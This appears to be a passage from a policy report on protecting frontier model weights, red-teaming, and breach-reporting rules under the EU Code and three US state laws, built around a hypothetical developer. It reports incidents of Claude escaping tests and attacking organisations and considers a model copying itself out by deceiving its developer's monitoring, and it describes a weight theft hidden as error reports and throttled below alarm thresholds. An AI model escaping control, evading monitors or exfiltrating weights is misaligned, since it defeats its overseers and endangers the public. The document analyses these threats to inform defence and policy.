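Larkfield can get more from a small team by starting it on a researcher's laptop, as if a phishing email had already worked. The team can then spend its three weeks on the inner barriers, which matter most for protecting the weights. If Larkfield doesn't warn its security staff, it also learns how long they take to notice the intrusion.

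Hired attackers have to obey the law, so they can't blackmail an administrator or secretly plant a chip at a supplier's factory, as a foreign intelligence agency can. Larkfield can examine its defences against those methods on paper but can't fully test them.

Integrity tests have a similar sampling problem. Larkfield might have an actor pose as a recruiter and offer researchers $50,000 for an internal document. If two of its 300 researchers would accept, testing 30 at random has only about a 19 percent chance of finding either. The number who report the approach is a more useful measure. If 24 of the 30 do so within a day, a real spy who tried three researchers would have less than a 1 percent chance of going unreported.

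### Alarms that don't sound

The Code calls for detection tools on all networks and devices, and for a security team to watch the alerts. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records what programs do on each computer and flags suspicious behaviour. Intrusion detection systems do the same for network traffic.

Most alerts are false. If each of Larkfield's 900 employees has a laptop that raises one false alarm a month, the team will see 10,800 false alarms a year. If a real intrusion set off five alarms, they would be easy to miss, because there would be more than 2,000 false alarms for each real one. Larkfield can measure how well the team copes by running a harmless imitation attack and counting how many of its steps anyone notices.

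The incidents in which Claude escaped from tests and attacked three organisations show how much detection can miss. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), neither Anthropic nor the targets noticed the attacks until OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, which prompted Anthropic to review its own records. The Record attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company involved in the evaluations, that left the machines running Claude open to the internet. Because the evidence was already in Anthropic's records, Larkfield should keep its logs long enough to search them again when another company announces a new kind of attack.

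### What a security certificate covers

Business customers often ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. For SOC 2, an accounting firm examines whether a company's controls meet American criteria and, in the more thorough version, whether they worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certifier checks that the company identifies its risks, chooses controls to deal with them and reviews the results.

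Both are useful evidence of the ordinary routines in Appendix 4.1, such as removing the accounts of people who leave, but neither specifies an attacker that the company must be able to stop. An auditor might examine 25 requests for access to Heron's weights and find that a manager approved every one, but this wouldn't show whether someone with a zero-day could get in without making a request. The auditor might also confirm that Larkfield installs updates within a week, but no update fixes a zero-day, which states can afford to collect.

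The company also decides which systems the examination covers. Larkfield could get a genuine certificate for its customer service platform while leaving out the training cluster. A customer should read the description of the scope before the conclusion and ask whether it includes every place that holds weights.

Some certificates may not even be genuine. Tom's Hardware describes how unauthorised users got access to Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, after a chain of breaches. They were helped by information from a breach at Mercor, which handles data for AI developers. That breach followed one at LiteLLM, a software supplier that had allegedly relied on fake security credentials from a company called Delve. Delve can't be blamed for the whole chain, because a fake certificate doesn't let an attacker in by itself. But customers who trust one may not ask the questions that would have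 exposed a weak supplier.

### The reporting rules side by side

A developer that discovers a breach must quickly work out whom to tell. The table shows how each set of rules applies to a theft of model weights.

| Rules | When a theft counts | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Commitment 9 | If it is a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes exfiltration of weights | 5 days after becoming aware | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Article 78 of the AI Act |
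| California, SB 53 | Only if death or bodily injury results | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public records requests |
| New York, RAISE Act | Only if death or bodily injury results | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from freedom of information requests |
| Illinois | Only if death or bodily injury results | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | Exempt from freedom of information requests |

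In the three states, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This shorter deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

The Illinois General Assembly and the other two legislatures list the same four kinds of incident. Three involve harm: injuries that result from tampering with or stealing model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and death or injury caused by losing control of a model. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

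The EU Code has a much broader reporting trigger. Its glossary defines exfiltration as access to or transfer of weights "or associated assets" from secure storage, whether by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The Code sets reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

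Under the Code, the AI Act's definitions prevail, and the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death or serious harm to property. If Larkfield didn't want to report a theft with no known consequences, it could argue that the theft doesn't qualify. The AI Office would be unlikely to agree, since the Code specifically mentions exfiltration of weights, and that mention would have almost no effect under Larkfield's reading.

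Reports to Illinois are shorter than reports under the Code. They include the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Reports under the Code cover the chain of events, the harm, the developer's response and what it recommends the authorities do, with an analysis of the root cause to follow later. Developers can say if they don't yet know some of this information.

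Illinois, California and New York all let officials share a confidential report with other parts of government. In Illinois and California, they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity. Under the New York State Senate's text, the office may consider those risks but doesn't have to, although the report remains exempt from freedom of information requests after the office shares it. A developer reporting in New York should therefore be especially careful to leave out technical details that the law doesn't require.

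### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral, whose founders used to work at DOGE, the US government's efficiency initiative, sells AI security tools to government and business. Ifeng's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese-language report that draws on *The Washington Post*, gives both companies' accounts.

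Cathedral said it was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme and that its agents got into the company's systems within 12 hours. They used flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. They reached meeting notes, details of salaries and job offers, and staff discussions of advanced AI models on Slack, a workplace chat service. Cathedral described a severe gap between what attackers can now do and the defences around America's most sensitive technology. It said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

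Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but called it limited. It said the researchers had reached parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contact details for customers and partners and basic user account records. They had not reached customers' messages to Claude, Claude's replies, or the code or weights of Anthropic's AI systems. Anthropic said its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It had found no sign that anyone else used the flaws. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk to national security, breaking some of the bounty's rules and not fully disclosing what it did.

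The companies agree more than their tone suggests. Anthropic said that Cathedral spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the suppliers' products. If so, the 12 hours may cover only the successful part of the attack. But real attackers would also change targets, and their earlier failures would not make the breach less serious. Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the newspaper's invitation. He concluded that Cathedral had found a significant problem in how Anthropic managed outside software, and that Anthropic could have handled it better, though it is hard for any company.

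Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack, so it has a reason to make the results sound alarming. Anthropic has the opposite incentive. Its statement about the weights is reassuring, but it offers less reassurance about algorithmic insights, which can be short enough to fit in one Slack message, as Larkfield's filtering rule is.

None of the state AI laws would require a report, because nobody reached the weights, nobody was hurt, and no model escaped its developer's control. California's law was the only one in force at the time, but the New York and Illinois definitions would give the same result.

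The answer is less obvious under the Code. Slack messages about a model are probably not "associated assets" in secure storage, although the Code doesn't define the phrase. The intrusion looks more like a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss doesn't need its own report within five days, but it can be a reason to update the Model Report. The Code also covers cyberattacks in which a developer's model played a part, so the company whose model ran Cathedral's agents might also have had to consider whether to report. It could argue that a test under a bug bounty is not a serious breach, unless Anthropic is right that Cathedral broke the rules.

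Privacy laws can separately require a company to notify regulators or the people affected when personal details leak, and they apply to a salary record whether or not the company trains AI models. Anthropic told federal officials about the intrusion, although none of the state AI laws required it to.

### A theft that hurts nobody yet

Suppose that on 8 March 2027 an analyst at Larkfield, searching old traffic logs, finds that 125 gigabytes left the research network over three weeks in January. The data was disguised as error reports to a software supplier, which never received them. Heron's weights take up 125 gigabytes when compressed to one bit each. The transfer set off no alarm because it ran at about half the rate the network's cap allows. On 10 March, Larkfield confirms that someone has a copy of the weights. It doesn't know who, and nobody has reported any harm.

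Larkfield should tell the AI Office by 13 March, five days after the analyst's discovery, rather than by 15 March, five days after the confirmation, because reasonable suspicion is enough to start the five days under the Code. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Larkfield can't get the copy back, but the Code requires it to repair the harm only "if possible", so it can close the case once it has fixed the weakness and dealt with the remaining risk.

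Larkfield doesn't have to report the theft in California, New York or Illinois. In all three states, the definition of catastrophic risk covers billion-dollar damage, which can include the loss of intangible property. But the damage must come from something the model did, such as evading its developer's control, and here a person took a file.

If Heron had copied itself out by deceiving Larkfield's monitoring, Larkfield might have to report to all three states even without any injury, provided the episode showed that the catastrophic risk had materially increased. Larkfield would not have to report if a spy had deceived the monitoring and taken the same file.

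Suppose that in November the police arrest a man for poisoning a neighbour, who survives. He had followed instructions from a copy of Heron that no longer refused such requests. By then, the AI Office would have known about the theft for eight months. If the neighbour's bodily injury resulted from the theft, Larkfield must also report the theft to New York and Illinois within 72 hours of learning enough to believe this, and to California within 15 days.

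Larkfield might also dispute the connection. The man could have found similar instructions elsewhere, and Larkfield can't examine a copy it doesn't control. In most cases it would never learn that a stolen copy was involved, so the developer usually can't observe the condition that makes a theft reportable.

In the meantime, the state laws do prohibit Larkfield from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. It would probably break that rule if it told customers in April that nobody outside the company had Heron's weights, but it could avoid the problem by saying nothing.

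### Whether a theft alone should trigger a report

New York's original reporting trigger was wider. A Mondaq summary of the first version explains that developers had to report an event, such as unauthorised access to the weights, that suggested a model could cause critical harm. Larkfield would have had 72 hours to report the January theft to the state's Attorney General and its homeland security division. On 27 March 2026, the governor signed the amendment that replaced this version, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that matching California's law more closely may make it easier for developers to comply in several states.

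Consistency helps during a breach, when the same few people are trying to stop the attack and write the reports. A narrow reporting trigger also has advantages. "Unauthorised access" could include a researcher opening a checkpoint because its permissions were set incorrectly. If 15 developers each had one such case a week, officials would receive 780 reports a year and could easily overlook the one that mattered. Developers might also search their logs less carefully if they had to report every discovery within 72 hours.

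Early publicity can also help attackers. A thief who reads about the investigation can delete evidence and change methods. Other attackers can look for the same weakness at similar companies before anyone fixes it. Another problem is that a company may publish before it has told every victim. According to The Record, when Anthropic published its July disclosure, it had not yet contacted one of the three organisations that Claude had attacked.

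This is a strong argument against immediate public announcements, but a weaker one against confidential reports, which all three states already exempt from public records requests. A report can still leak from a government office. Larkfield could reduce the damage from a leak by describing the theft in two sentences and leaving out the route until the company had closed it. The "short and plain statement" in Illinois would allow this.

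The injury condition is also stricter than it needs to be to prevent over-reporting. Requiring a report only when weights have left the developer's control, or probably have, would already exclude the case of the researcher with the wrong permission. If each of 15 developers suspected one such theft a year, officials would get a report every three or four weeks, which is few enough to read them all.

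A state emergency office can't recover stolen weights, but it could pass the report to federal agencies that might know who the thief was. Those agencies could then warn other developers that use the same supplier. OpenAI's public disclosure in July led Anthropic to find three incidents that it had missed, which is good evidence that one company's disclosure can help another. A confidential report, though, helps other companies only if officials pass on the lesson.

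Narrow triggers also distort the record that legislators will use when they revise these laws. Each state must publish yearly anonymised reports on critical safety incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. California could accurately report no incidents for a year even if thieves had copied three frontier models. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and that early decisions, including how to sort this information, will shape the system for years. According to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, a 2025 expert report on AI policy written for California went further and raised the idea of a public registry like those for aviation and medicines.

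The European trigger is better for stolen weights because a theft can't be undone, and a warning is most useful in the months before anyone misuses the copy. The states could adopt this trigger by dropping the injury condition for copies that leave the developer's control and keeping it for lesser kinds of access. Under the Code, a report is also not an admission of wrongdoing, and a similar clause in the state laws would give developers less reason to avoid looking for breaches.

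Without waiting for an amendment, Larkfield could promise in its published safety framework to report any theft of weights to all three states within 72 hours. New York can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework, so it could enforce the promise. Larkfield's lawyers would probably object that its competitors had made no such promise.
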